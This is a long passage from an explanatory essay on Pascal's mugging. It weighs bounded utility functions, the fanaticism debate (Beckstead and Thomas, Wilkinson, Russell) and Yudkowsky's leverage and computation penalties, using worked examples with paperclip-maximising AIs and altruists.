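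The St Petersburg ticket loses most of its value in a finite world. Suppose a paperclip maximiser is certain that nobody could ever make more than 10⁵⁸ clips, roughly the number the known universe could supply. Even if every larger prize yields that maximum, the ticket is worth only about 194 clips. The AI would refuse to trade a prize of 128 clips, plus a fee of 100 clips, for a new ticket.

But the limit keeps the ticket's expected value finite only if the agent is certain of it. If the agent gives even a one-in-a-trillion chance to the seller being able to pay any prize, and values clips without limit, the expected value is infinite again. The agent will then trade every prize it wins for a new ticket, so the seller keeps collecting fees and never has to prove that he can pay. Like the mugger in Pascal's mugging, he relies on the agent giving his claim a tiny probability of being true.

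An agent can avoid the sure loss if its confidence that the seller can pay falls fast enough as the prizes grow. A prize of 2ⁿ adds 2ⁿ × 1/2ⁿ = 1 to the ticket's value, multiplied by the probability that the seller can pay it. If the agent is certain he can pay 2⁴⁰ and halves the probability with each further doubling, all the prizes above 2⁴⁰ together add only 1. A complexity prior does not make the probability fall this fast, because some enormous numbers have short descriptions.

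## Utility functions with an upper and lower limit

If an agent's utility has finite upper and lower limits, its expected utilities always converge, and neither the ticket seller nor McGee's bookmaker can trap it in a sure loss. A mugger can still get money from it, but how believable he has to be depends on his price and on how far the agent is from its limits.

### The lowest probability worth paying for

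The agent should pay if D × V > c. A mugger can name any number of lives, but V is an amount of the agent's own utility, so it can't exceed the distance from the agent's present utility, u, to one of the limits. The break-even probability, c / V, therefore can't fall below

- c / (upper limit − u) for a promise
- c / (u − lower limit) for a threat

Suppose the distance to the relevant limit is a billion times the cost, so the lowest break-even probability is 10⁻⁹. If D is 10⁻¹², the best possible promise has an expected value of a thousandth of the cost, and the agent refuses whether the mugger offers a googolplex happy days or 3^^^3. If D is 10⁻⁶, the best possible promise has an expected value of a thousand times the cost, and the agent pays for any promise that would take it more than a thousandth of the way to the limit.

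Beyond a certain point, the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number and has to make his story more believable instead. Raising D from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁹ takes about 10 bits of evidence. He would provide that much by performing a feat that a real wizard could always perform but a fraud could manage only one time in a thousand.

### Three openings for a mugger

A paperclip maximiser could have a utility of n / (n + k), where n is the number of clips that ever exist and k is a trillion. Its utility is 0 with no clips and ½ with a trillion, and it approaches 1 as the number grows. Both this bounded maximiser and an AI whose utility is n always prefer more clips to fewer, so their choices can differ only when outcomes are uncertain. The first 1,000 clips raise the bounded maximiser's utility by about 10⁻⁹, a billionth of its upper limit.

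A designer might find this limit too low, because once the AI expects 10¹⁵ clips, all the others that the universe could supply would add only 0.001 to its utility. Raising k to 10⁵⁸ would keep further clips valuable to the AI, but it would also lower the break-even probability for giving up 1,000 clips to around 10⁻⁵⁵. The AI would then give in to a threat against a galaxy's worth of clips even if it thought the threat had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being real.

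An altruist faces the same choice. Russell quotes Bostrom's estimate that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, could contain 10²³ people. An altruist whose limit is high enough to value all those lives almost equally should give up one life for any chance above roughly 10⁻²³ of securing them. The mugger can therefore appeal to space settlement instead of claiming magic powers.

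A mugger can also take advantage of an agent that is doing well. This table uses the AI with k at a trillion and a price of 1,000 clips:

| Clips the AI expects | Its utility | Lowest break-even probability for a promise | Lowest break-even probability for a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 9.9 × 10¹³ | 0.99 | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻¹³ |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.999999 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻²¹ |

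In the middle row, the AI refuses every promise with a probability of 10⁻¹² but gives in to a large enough threat with the same probability, because it can gain only 0.01 in utility but could lose 0.99. Giving up 1,000 clips now lowers its utility by 10⁻¹³, compared with 10⁻⁹ when it had none. Under any bounded utility function, threats become more effective as the agent approaches its upper limit if the mugger's demand stays fixed, because the utility lost by handing over the clips shrinks towards zero while the possible loss from the threat does not. Promises also become more effective under some bounded utility functions, but not all.

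The limits do restrict how much an agent can lose to such threats, a protection that an agent with unbounded utility lacks. An agent with bounded utility would give up at most a trillionth of its full range of utility to avert a threat with a probability of 10⁻¹², so it would lose at most a millionth of that range to a million such threats.

Third, a wager could exploit the agent's uncertainty about how close it is to a limit. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians have good evidence that the past was equally happy, but can't rule out that an earlier generation falsified the records. They compare a policy that would modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are true with one that would benefit only a few people, and only if the records are false. An agent near its upper limit may choose the second policy, because extra benefits would add little to its utility unless the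 records are false.

A mugger could use this without promising anything enormous. Suppose the AI believes that 10¹⁸ clips exist in distant galaxies. A stranger says that he forged the evidence for them, that they don't exist, and that he will repay a loan of 1,000 clips with a million. The AI puts the probability that all of this is true at 10⁻¹², and the probability that the distant clips don't exist but he won't repay at 10⁻¹⁰.

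- If the distant clips exist, the loan costs the AI only 10⁻²¹.
- If they are missing and he keeps the loan, it costs 10⁻⁹, or 10⁻¹⁹ after multiplying by the probability.
- If he is telling the truth, the million clips are worth about 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻¹⁸ after multiplying by the probability.

The expected gain is about ten times the expected cost, so the AI lends him the clips. An AI that valued every clip equally would refuse, because it would be giving up 1,000 clips for an expected return of a millionth of a clip.

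### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Setting a limit also changes which gambles an agent accepts when nobody is trying to exploit it. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of ranking gambles has at least one of three unattractive properties:

- **Recklessness:** for any sure payoff, however good, and any probability above zero, however small, some finite payoff is large enough that the gamble is better.
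- **Timidity:** in some cases, no increase in a payoff can make up for a slight drop in its probability.
- **Non-transitivity:** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof generalises the devil's offer to the dying person, who trades one sure year of life for ever longer lives at ever lower odds. It starts with any sure payoff. If the ranking isn't timid, some larger payoff more than makes up for a slight drop in probability, so the new gamble is better. The same is true of each further drop, and enough of these trades bring the probability below any given level above zero. If the ranking is also transitive, the last gamble is better than the sure payoff, so the ranking is reckless.

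Beckstead and Thomas argue that slight drops can take the probability below any level above zero, even if a series of smaller and smaller drops would never pass that level. Once the probability is close to the level, one slight drop will reach it and another will go below it.

For an expected-utility maximiser, recklessness is equivalent to having no upper limit on utility, and timidity to having one. Suppose the dying person's utility for n years of life is n / (n + 100). This person accepts the devil's first five trades, which lead to a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years, a lifespan with a utility of 0.999001. The sixth trade would multiply the probability by 0.999, and no lifespan has a utility above 1, so the person would turn it down even if it offered a googolplex years.

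Refusing the sixth trade might seem reasonable to someone thinking about their own life. In *Summary*, a short account of the paper, Francis finds timidity much harder to accept when each ticket instead saves ten times as many lives as the last. Beckstead and Thomas construct a case of this kind with a raffle. There is a 10% chance that someone draws the golden ticket, in which case a machine saves 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to modify the machine so that it saves 10,000 lives, but with a 1% chance of failing and saving only 999. The next modification raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After a thousand modifications, there is a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives, and a 0.1% chance that someone draws the ticket and the machine saves nobody.

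An agent with a low enough limit prefers the original machine. If its preferences are transitive, it must have rejected at least one modification. It therefore gave up a 9.9% chance of saving ten times as many lives to avoid a 0.1% chance of saving one fewer. Every timid ranking implies a choice like this for some set of numbers.

Limits also affect choices that involve no small probabilities. In another of their examples, a fair coin decides between a very long life and a short period of misery:

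| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10¹⁰ happy years | An hour of misery |
| Option B | 10⁸⁰ happy years | An hour and a second of misery |

If 10¹⁰ years already bring the agent very close to its upper limit, it chooses A to avoid the extra second. A lower limit leads to the opposite mistake. Suppose heads meant years of torture instead. If 10¹⁰ years already brought the agent close enough to its lower limit, it would accept 10⁸⁰ years to avoid one second of misery on tails. Beckstead and Thomas find such risk-seeking especially implausible. But an agent needs a lower limit to resist threats, because an upper limit only restricts how much a mugger's promises can be worth to it.

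Recklessness causes problems besides making the agent easy to mug. A reckless agent would give up any certain finite good for any chance, however small, of a large enough finite payoff. If it also ranks an infinite payoff above every finite one, it must prefer any chance of the infinite payoff to any certain finite good.

Giving up transitivity does not protect an agent from exploitation. Suppose an agent prefers each of the devil's tickets to the one before, but prefers the first to the last. It will pay a small fee for each trade, pay again to swap the last ticket for the first, and end up with its original ticket and less money.

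### The argument from ancient Egypt

McMahan and Parfit objected to average utilitarianism because it implies that having a child makes the world better only if the child will be happier than the average person who ever lives. To find out, prospective parents would have to research how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends a similar argument against anyone who rejects fanaticism, the view that for any modest sure good, some tiny chance of a large enough good is better.

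Bounded utility has this problem even when the agent knows all the facts. Suppose an altruist's utility is n / (n + 1,000), where n is the number of good lives in the whole of history. The altruist can add 1,000 good lives for certain or take a 30% chance of adding 10,000. If nobody else ever lives, the sure option has a utility of 0.5 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.27. But if 100,000 Egyptians had good lives, the gamble adds nearly three times as much expected utility as the sure option. The altruist has to count the Egyptians before it can choose, although its choice won't affect them.

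Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people now in extreme poverty could have trivial value because wonderful things happened long ago in distant galaxies.

The argument for fanaticism uses a case in which the agent is uncertain about the past:

| | 10% chance | 0.1% chance | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good lives in Egypt | 1 million | 0 | 0 |
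| Added by option A | 0 | 1 million | 0 |
| Added by option B | 1 trillion | 0 | 0 |
| Total with A | 1 million | 1 million | 0 |
| Total with B | 1 trillion and 1 million | 0 | 0 |

Option B is clearly better, because it has a hundred times the chance of adding a million times as many lives. But the altruist chooses option A, because it compares the total number of lives under each option rather than the number each option adds. A million lives already give it a utility of 0.999, so it prefers a 10.1% chance of a million lives to a 10% chance of a trillion.

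Under the principle Wilkinson calls Separability for Options, adding the same unaffected events to both options never changes which is better. If we accept this principle, the altruist must choose B, and must do the same in every similar case. A large enough payoff can then always make up for a slight drop in probability, and fanaticism follows by Beckstead and Thomas's chain of trades.

### The objection from Russell and Goodsell

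Russell, drawing on work by Goodsell, used the lotteries for two galaxies to show that this principle conflicts with the conclusion it is supposed to support. Wilkinson illustrates the conflict with a coin. Gamble H gives a St Petersburg lottery ticket if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, while gamble T does the opposite. H and T are equally good, because they offer the same chances of the same prizes. Now suppose that H is also taking place in ancient Egypt, and depends on the same coin:

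| | ½ chance | ¼ chance | ⅛ chance | and so on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H here and H in Egypt | 0 | 4 | 8 | … |
| T here and H in Egypt | 2 | 4 | 8 | … |

Choosing H here doubles the prize on heads and leaves nothing on tails, while choosing T guarantees one ordinary ticket. The two rows differ only in the first column, so T is now better than H, although Egypt is the same in both cases. A fanatic, who values these tickets above any sure payoff, must therefore give up something even more basic to accept the principle.

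Wilkinson replies by weakening the principle so that it applies only when the distant events are probabilistically independent of the agent's options, meaning that learning how one turned out gives no information about the other. The weaker principle doesn't apply to the coin case, because the coin decides both gambles. It also doesn't apply to the earlier table, where the Egyptians have good lives exactly when B succeeds, so Wilkinson needs another argument for fanaticism.

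Suppose a safe option saves one life, and a risky one has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving many more than a trillion. The agent is extremely uncertain about the total value of the past, and its probabilities follow a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with unusually heavy tails, whose width is at least a trillion lives. For any total the agent might hope to reach, the safe option makes the difference only if the world would otherwise fall short by less than one life, which is very unlikely on such a wide curve. The risky option can make up a huge shortfall, and is at least as likely to make the difference. It therefore gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given total, and a better chance of reaching some.

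Decision theorists say the risky option stochastically dominates the safe one, and nearly all of them agree that an agent should therefore prefer it. By the weaker principle, the risky option must also be better when the agent ignores the past, which is what fanaticism claims.

An altruist with bounded utility can reject the weaker principle, but when it is this uncertain about the past, it must still prefer the risky option, because maximising any utility that rises with total value respects stochastic dominance. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* cites Tarsney's argument that reasonable uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets is enough for this in many cases, at least for probabilities down to one in a billion. The limit on utility may therefore not protect the altruist from a mugger whose story has a one-in-a-billion chance of being true. It can still help if the chance is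 10⁻¹⁰⁰, unless the altruist's uncertainty is vastly greater. The result also requires that total value could be hugely negative, so it does not apply to an AI that only counts paperclips.

Wilkinson argues that there is reason to accept the weaker principle even if we reject the stronger one. Whatever the agent might learn about an independent past, he says, it would face the same two options, with the same amount added to every outcome. If one option is better in every such case, it should be better overall. He thinks the added amount doesn't affect which option is better because that depends on the differences between outcomes rather than their absolute values.

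A defender of bounded utility has no reason to grant this, because a fixed addition moves the agent closer to its limit. Wilkinson also notes that his principle and stochastic dominance together imply almost every verdict of expected value theory. Under that theory, 1,000 lives are always a thousand times as good as one, and anyone who doubts this has a reason to doubt the principle. The argument does show that a bounded altruist must let remote facts influence its choices, which many people will find hard to accept.

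Wilkinson's other objection uses the ancient Indus Valley, about which historians know even less. An agent might prefer the risky option while it is uncertain about the Indus Valley, yet know that it would stop preferring it whatever archaeologists found. This seems irrational, but an agent that maximises a bounded utility avoids it, because some possible discoveries would lead it to choose the risky option. Russell points out that the principle behind the objection counts against fanatics. They can prefer one St Petersburg ticket to a slightly worse one, yet be willing to exchange whatever prize the better ticket pays out for the worse ticket.

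### Attempts to leave Egypt out

Russell describes a utility function that has a limit for happy lives and still lets an agent ignore the Egyptians. If n happy lives have a utility of −2⁻ⁿ, utility rises from −1 towards 0 as n grows. Adding ten Egyptians to every outcome divides every utility by 1,024, so it never changes which gamble is better. But the function has no lower limit if we count unhappy lives as negative values of n. Ten of them have a utility of −1,024, and a hundred have about −10³⁰. The agent can refuse any sufficiently improbable promise, but a mugger can always threaten it with enough unhappy lives.

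Russell proves that this is part of a more general problem. Given some fairly standard principles, an agent that ignores a known, fixed past must be fanatical about gains or about losses. One of these principles, Compensation, holds that a large enough gain far away can make up for any loss nearby. An agent can avoid this result by rejecting Compensation. For example, it could add together two bounded utility functions, one for what happens nearby and one for what happens far away. Its choices here would then not depend on what happened in Egypt. But no number of happy lives in another galaxy could make up for a large enough loss in this one, and moving people between galaxies could make the world better or worse even if their lives stayed the same.

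A reader commenting on *Introduction to expected value fanaticism* suggests removing whatever the options have in common, then applying a bounded function to the remaining differences. The reader acknowledges that this method violates stochastic dominance and might seem ad hoc. The method also exposes the agent to a sure loss.

Suppose a three-sided die will decide how many people live, and the agent values a difference of d lives at d / (|d| + 1,000), where |d| is the size of the difference. A trader offers to move each number one place along, for a fee of 100 lives:

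| | Die shows 1 | Die shows 2 | Die shows 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| After one trade | 1,900 | 2,900 | 900 |
| After two trades | 2,800 | 800 | 1,800 |
| After three trades | 700 | 1,700 | 2,700 |

Each trade adds 900 lives on two sides of the die and removes 2,100 on the third. The agent values the gains at 0.47 each and the loss at 0.68, so it accepts every time. After three trades, 300 fewer people live whatever the die shows. An agent that applied its bounded function to the total number of lives would never accept all three trades.

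### Whether the limit is ad hoc

A limit chosen only to avoid paying muggers could be criticised for misrepresenting what the agent values. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that a hundredth apple can sensibly be worth less than the first, but that saying this about units of moral value is incoherent, because one more unit always adds one unit. Wilkinson also thinks that doubling the value of every outcome in two gambles shouldn't change which is better, and an agent with bounded utility violates this rule.

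This criticism works against a limit on value, but it doesn't show that a limit on utility is incoherent. Beckstead and Thomas distinguish the two. An agent could hold that each life saved adds the same value, and still refuse to risk a billion lives for a small chance of saving vastly more. Its bounded utility would then describe its attitude to risk. An agent's utilities reflect the gambles it would accept, so if no prize could persuade it to pay five dollars for a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of winning, no possible gain has more than 10¹⁰⁰ times the utility of the five dollars.

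Refusing to pay the mugger doesn't show that someone's utilities have a limit. They may simply think he is lying, or be unable to take such a small probability seriously. If their utilities do have a limit, they should also be willing to refuse the devil's sixth trade, reject one of the improvements to the raffle machine and let the Egyptians affect their decisions. Many people who would refuse the mugger would be unwilling to do any of these. For them, a limit low enough to stop the mugger would misdescribe their other preferences.

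Some people do think their own utility functions are bounded. One says so in *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a forum post defending bounded utility, but admits to having only several suggestive thought experiments and no properly satisfying argument. Birnbaum (2025), in *Against being fanatical*, opposes fanaticism using a formal account of how to build normative theories. *Why I'm a fanatic*, by contrast, argues that bounded utility has implausible consequences of its own, and that paradoxes such as the St Petersburg lottery show that infinity is strange rather than that fanaticism is flawed.

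An agent that can't decide between these views may act like a fanatic. *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* defends this conclusion, and Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, examines the decision rule that leads to it. Under this rule, the agent weights each moral theory's verdict by the probability that the theory is correct. Suppose an agent is 99% confident that the value of saving lives levels off, but gives a 1% chance to the view that every life counts equally. For any fixed exchange rate between the two theories' units, the second view determines the agent's choice if the number of lives is large enough. If promising 10³⁰ lives would persuade a convinced totalist, a mugger can persuade this agent by promising 10³², or more if the exchange rate is unfavourable.

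The agent can prevent this by treating its bounded utility function as a settled description of its preferences. An agent that is still trying to find out what is valuable can't do that unless it limits how much any one theory can influence its choices.

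## Lower priors for claims of great influence

An agent that values every life equally, with no upper limit, can still refuse a mugger if it thinks large stakes are unlikely enough. The complexity prior doesn't make them unlikely enough. The economist Robin Hanson suggested also reducing a claim's prior probability in proportion to the number of people the agent could affect if the claim were true. *Pascal's Muggle* calls this a leverage penalty.

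### Counting who can be responsible

Hanson's reasoning is that very few people can hold unique power over a large number of others. To turn this into a number, Yudkowsky adds two limits. At most ten people can be solely responsible for an event, and at most ten events can settle any one person's fate. He concludes that a randomly chosen agent has at most a 100/X chance of being solely responsible for the fate of X people. A short count shows where this comes from. In a world of N people:

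1. At most 10N events settle somebody's fate, if we count an event once for each person it affects.
2. Each has at most ten people responsible for it, which gives at most 100N pairs of a responsible person and an affected person.
3. Anyone responsible for X people accounts for X of these pairs, so at most 100N/X people have that much power.
4. A person chosen at random from the N is therefore one of them with a probability of at most 100/X.

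In a world of a million people, for example, at most 10,000 can each be responsible for the fate of 10,000 others, which is one person in a hundred. The chance of being responsible for the fate of 3^^^3 people is at most 100/3^^^3.

To apply the penalty to itself, an agent has to reason as if it could have been anyone. Suppose a trillion people enter a lottery with one winner, and pranksters posing as lottery officials visit a million of them. If someone claiming to be an official knocks at an entrant's door, the odds are a million to one that it is a prank, even though somebody did win. A bystander who overhears the visitor should be just as doubtful as the entrant. Similarly, the penalty implies that almost everyone who seems to hold the fate of 3^^^3 people has met a liar or is hallucinating.

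### The improbability of living on Earth

The penalty still allows people to believe that they matter a great deal. Yudkowsky supposes that the galaxies within our reach could support about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that this future depends on the roughly 10¹¹ humans who have ever lived. The probability that a randomly chosen century of life belongs to one of those humans is 10¹¹ / 10⁸⁰, or 10⁻⁶⁹. Yudkowsky puts the prior probability of being in their position at around 10⁻⁶⁸.

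Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, since 2²²⁶ is roughly 10⁶⁸. Yudkowsky thinks looking around a room is enough, because the eyes send the brain about a megabit per second. But the amount of data matters less than how rarely anyone else has the same experience. If one in 10⁷² of the other centuries of life included an experience indistinguishable from life on Earth, there would be 10⁸ such centuries elsewhere and 10¹¹ on Earth, so the odds in favour of being on Earth would be 1,000 to 1.

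Someone might also believe they are one of 10,000 people whose work or donations save this future. Being one of them is ten million times rarer than being human, but establishing it takes only another 23 bits of evidence. Yudkowsky therefore argues that the penalty requires an agent's experiences to be at least as rare as the influence it believes it has, but does not require modesty.

This also means the penalty gives little protection against a mugger who names a stake of this size. At most 100 of the 10¹¹ humans could be solely responsible for the whole future, so for an agent that knows it is human, the remaining penalty is only one in a billion. A stranger who says that five dollars will save all 10⁸⁰ centuries is then offering an expected 10⁷¹ centuries, before any allowance for how unlikely his story is. His story would have to take 236 bits to describe before the expected gain fell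 to a single century.

Stakes of this size do not worry Yudkowsky, because he expects anyone in such an influential position to have many ways to affect the future that are reasonably likely to work. They would not need to act on tiny probabilities. If he is right, the agent refuses the stranger because it has better uses for the money.

### The most a century of evidence could prove

Yudkowsky estimates how much evidence one person could ever receive by imagining a century of sensory data arriving at a megabit per second, with at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of error in each bit. An error could produce any given bit even if the hypothesis were false, so no bit can favour the hypothesis by more than about a trillion to one.

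- A century lasts about 3.16 × 10⁹ seconds, which gives 3.16 × 10¹⁵ bits of data.
- Each bit contributes a likelihood ratio of at most 10¹².
- Multiplied together, they give a ratio of 10 to the power of 12 × 3.16 × 10¹⁵, or about 10^(3.8 × 10¹⁶).

This calculation assumes that errors occur independently. A single hallucination that faked everything would lower the ceiling. Yudkowsky's own figure is 10^(10²⁶) to one, with an exponent more than two billion times as large as the one calculated here.

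Even that is far from enough when the mugger names a large stake. A prior of one in a googolplex takes a likelihood ratio of 10^(10¹⁰⁰) to overcome. 3^^^3 is a tower of more than seven trillion threes, and Yudkowsky's ceiling is smaller than a tower of five. He adds that well before reaching the ceiling, an agent would start to worry about Boltzmann brains, which are minds that form by chance with false memories. In a large enough universe, they should greatly outnumber people with unique power over 3^^^3 others.

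The ceiling depends on the minimum error rate. An agent could assign a probability of 1/3^^^3 to seeing a particular flash of light if the mugger is lying, and then a single flash would convince it. Probability theory allows this, but an agent with fallible senses shouldn't be that confident that it won't see the flash.

### Refusing and paying under a torn sky

The Muggle in Yudkowsky's title is the Harry Potter books' term for a person without magic. In his story, a man in shabby clothes offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars. The Muggle refuses, putting the probability that the offer is real at about one in a googolplex. The man then opens a fiery gap in the sky, and people in the next street scream. The Muggle accepts that the man is a Matrix Lord, but remains certain that he won't save a googolplex people, and still refuses.

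A few days later, a colleague of the Muggle's finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. If they are correct, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create about a googolplex people. The Muggle rejects the equations because they would give people on Earth too much influence. The colleague wonders whether their actions might have no net effect on that future. The Muggle replies that with so few people on Earth, each must have at least a ten-trillionth of the influence. Dividing a googolplex by ten trillion only subtracts 13 from its exponent of 10¹⁰⁰, so the Muggle still finds the colleague's influence far too great to believe.

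A prior that can overrule any amount of physical evidence seems clearly wrong. But the Muggle has also made a mistake about the five dollars, by looking at the probability and forgetting to multiply it by the stake. Yudkowsky gives the correct calculation for an offer of 3^^^3 lives. He would have put the chance of seeing the sky tear open at less than one in a billion, so the sight has a likelihood ratio of at least 10⁹:

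(10⁹ / 3^^^3) × 3^^^3 = 10⁹ lives

The agent should therefore pay, even though it is still almost certain that the mugger is lying. Yudkowsky finds this less stupid than refusing, but he is uneasy about an agent that hands over money while claiming to be so sure that paying will do no good.

If X lives are at stake, the prior is 1/X and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of L, then the expected number of lives is L / X × X = L, so the size of the stake cancels out. The mugger gains nothing by changing 3^^^3 to 3^^^^3 and has to provide stronger evidence instead. Voting in a close election follows the same pattern, since the chance of casting the deciding vote is very roughly one in the number of voters, and at least that many people are affected. Many people think voting is worthwhile for this reason, so acting on a probability that shrinks as the stake grows isn't inherently strange, though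 it becomes strange when the probability is as small as 10⁹ / 3^^^3.

### Why the agent also needs a complexity penalty

An agent that uses only the leverage penalty is very easy to exploit. If the mugger provides no evidence, L is 1, and his offer is worth one life in expectation. At five dollars, that is a bargain if saving a life elsewhere costs $2,000. In another of Yudkowsky's dialogues, the agent haggles, and the mugger agrees to save 3^^^3/500 lives for a penny. The agent gives this a probability of 500/3^^^3, so it still expects to save one life and accepts the deal.

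The leverage penalty alone also does not make expected utilities converge. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 1/n to the hypothesis that paying would save exactly n lives, for every n from 3^^^3 upwards. Each hypothesis adds one life to the expected total, so the total is infinite. The probabilities also add up to more than 1.

Combining the two penalties solves both problems. If a hypothesis takes k bits to describe and says that paying saves n lives, its contribution is

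2⁻ᵏ × (1/n) × n = 2⁻ᵏ lives.

Under the complexity prior, these terms add up to at most 1. De Blanc's proof that expected utilities don't converge no longer applies, because dividing by the stake makes the probabilities of some hypotheses fall faster than any computable function.

The combined penalty also makes the agent harder to persuade. Five dollars would buy 1/400 of a life elsewhere, so a mugger whose story takes 1,000 bits to describe must provide about 991 bits of evidence. The torn sky provides only 30 bits if its likelihood ratio is a billion to one. In that case the agent should keep its money, as the Muggle did. The agent has a better reason, though, because a person could in principle receive 991 bits of evidence.

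Yudkowsky thinks a prior should describe a way the world could be, so he looks for a reality in which these probabilities would be the true frequencies. The best he can find is a multiverse containing every possible universe. Each universe has an amount of reality that halves with every extra bit in its description, and that amount is split among everything inside it. He calls this reality "magical reality fluid", a deliberately silly name to mark how confused he is about it. The picture shows that the two penalties are consistent with each other, but it isn't evidence that reality works this way.

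### Stakes that cannot observe anything

Hanson's argument treats the agent as equally likely to be the person with influence or any one of the people affected. An agent that values paperclips can't appeal to this symmetry, because paperclips can't reason about whether they control the fate of others. In a universe with one AI and 3^^^3 paperclips that depend on it, an agent chosen at random is certain to be the AI. Counting agents therefore gives the AI no reason to doubt the mugger, and it still gives in to a large enough threat.

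*The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* raises this problem in general terms. The penalty works only if moral worth is tied to agency. Otherwise, a mugger can describe a world with a vast number of things that matter but cannot act. An altruist that cares about animals too simple to make decisions would be vulnerable in the same way.

Yudkowsky also states the penalty in terms of causal graphs, without mentioning agents. A causal graph is a diagram of what affects what, and its points are called nodes. If the graph is finite, at most 100 in 3^^^3 nodes can have a unique position with respect to 3^^^3 others. Every paperclip involves at least one node, so this version covers paperclips.

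The penalty still applies even though the AI already knows that it isn't a paperclip, provided the AI compares universes of different sizes. Suppose two universes are equally simple and each contains one AI that hears the threat, but one has a million nodes and the other has 3^^^3. A random node has a one-in-a-million chance of being that AI in the small universe and a 1/3^^^3 chance in the large one. Hearing the threat is therefore evidence for the small universe, where the mugger can't have 3^^^3 paperclips to destroy.

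Counting nodes, unlike counting people, also covers a promise of 3^^^3 happy years for one person, because every moment of that life has its own nodes. But the penalty makes expected utilities converge only if the agent's utility function limits how much each node can matter, even if it doesn't limit the total. If a single moment of pain could be 3^^^3 times as bad as a pinprick, a mugger could threaten that moment without describing a large universe.

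### Penalising long computations

Another approach assigns lower probabilities to hypotheses whose programs take longer to run. In the simplest version, the agent divides the complexity prior, 2⁻ᵏ for a program of k bits, by the number of steps. If a program needs at least one step for each paperclip it produces, a hypothesis with 3^^^3 paperclips has a probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ / 3^^^3. This protects a paperclip maximiser without requiring it to reason as if it could have been one of the paperclips.

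A penalty on memory has to be steeper, because a program can reuse its memory. With m bits, it can pass through 2ᵐ different states, so it might produce a vast number of lives one after another. Dividing the probability by m leaves the expected number of lives unlimited. Halving the probability for each bit of memory would be enough to limit it, if each life takes at least one state.

A steeper penalty on running time gives every step a 1/R chance of making the program fail, so a program that needs N steps finishes with a probability of about e^(−N/R). If each life takes one step, the mugger does best by offering R lives, which are worth R/e lives in expectation before the complexity penalty. With R at 10¹²⁰, his story would have to take about 397 bits to specify for the complexity penalty to reduce this to one life. If the agent sets R too low, it has to deny that the universe is as large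 and old as it looks, but setting R too high lets a mugger exploit it. If it is unsure of R and uses a complexity prior over the possible values, it has to consider R = 3^^^3, and its expected utilities again fail to converge.

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky called penalties on time and memory a hack that solves the problem, and asked whether they were true. An agent that uses them should suspect that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes less computing than real galaxies. If the agent divides each explanation's prior probability by the number of steps its program takes, a backdrop that takes 10³⁰ times fewer steps is more probable unless its program is at least 100 bits longer. The agent would then see little point in helping anyone who lived in those galaxies. It might even conclude that the universe is a rough simulation of its own mind.

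Counting causal nodes leads to a similar problem. The known universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms and the solar system about 10⁵⁷. If nodes are proportional to atoms, an agent should think it more likely that the universe contains only the solar system and a painted sky, unless the painted sky adds more than 76 bits to the description. A sky that matched every telescope image might well add more than that, but an agent shouldn't need this calculation to believe in galaxies. Counting only observers avoids the problem, because lifeless galaxies contain none, but it doesn't protect against wagers that offer paperclips.

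### Whether such low probabilities are sincere

The blog post *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal’s Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* calls the leverage penalty a "crude hack" and objects that Yudkowsky treated the utility function as fixed and changed the probabilities to avoid paying muggers. A defender can reply that experience doesn't justify the complexity prior either, and everyone relies on something like it. But an agent needs some preference for simple hypotheses to learn anything, whereas it can predict well what it will see without a leverage penalty.

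One reader objected that the post's reasons for refusing muggers concern ordinary consequences, such as encouraging more liars. Without a leverage penalty, a tiny chance of saving a googolplex lives outweighs these consequences. The post's author conceded that Bayes's rule often implies something very like the penalty, and that the prior probability of a genuine mugger is as low as the penalty implies.

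Critics have also argued that nobody truly believes probabilities as low as 1/3^^^3. Suppose that after tearing open the sky, the mugger adds that if he is telling the truth about the lives, a certain unlikely horse will win tomorrow's race. Someone who had given the horse a 1% chance, and who gives the mugger a one-in-ten chance of being truthful, would raise the horse's chances to about 11% and might bet on it. An agent with a leverage penalty should leave them at 1%, because it is still certain that he is lying about the lives. The test is imperfect, since the agent might think he had exaggerated the number of lives but knew about the horse. But it suggests that most people would abandon the penalty once they saw the sky tear open, although Yudkowsky argues that they could reasonably keep the penalty until then.

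On this view, Yudkowsky's unease about paying at a probability of 10⁹ / 3^^^3 shows that his utility is bounded, since an agent with unbounded utility would not be uneasy if the prize were large enough.

The same critics describe a case that the penalty doesn't cover. Suppose there are 3^^^3 copies of the agent, and a Matrix Lord will approach just one of them and kill all the others if that copy refuses to pay. Any given copy is extremely unlikely to be the one he approaches. But if the agent chooses a policy for all its copies in advance, one of them is certain to meet him, so the penalty doesn't reduce the value of a policy of paying. The probability that this world exists depends only on its complexity, so it isn't nearly small enough to offset 3^^^3 lives.

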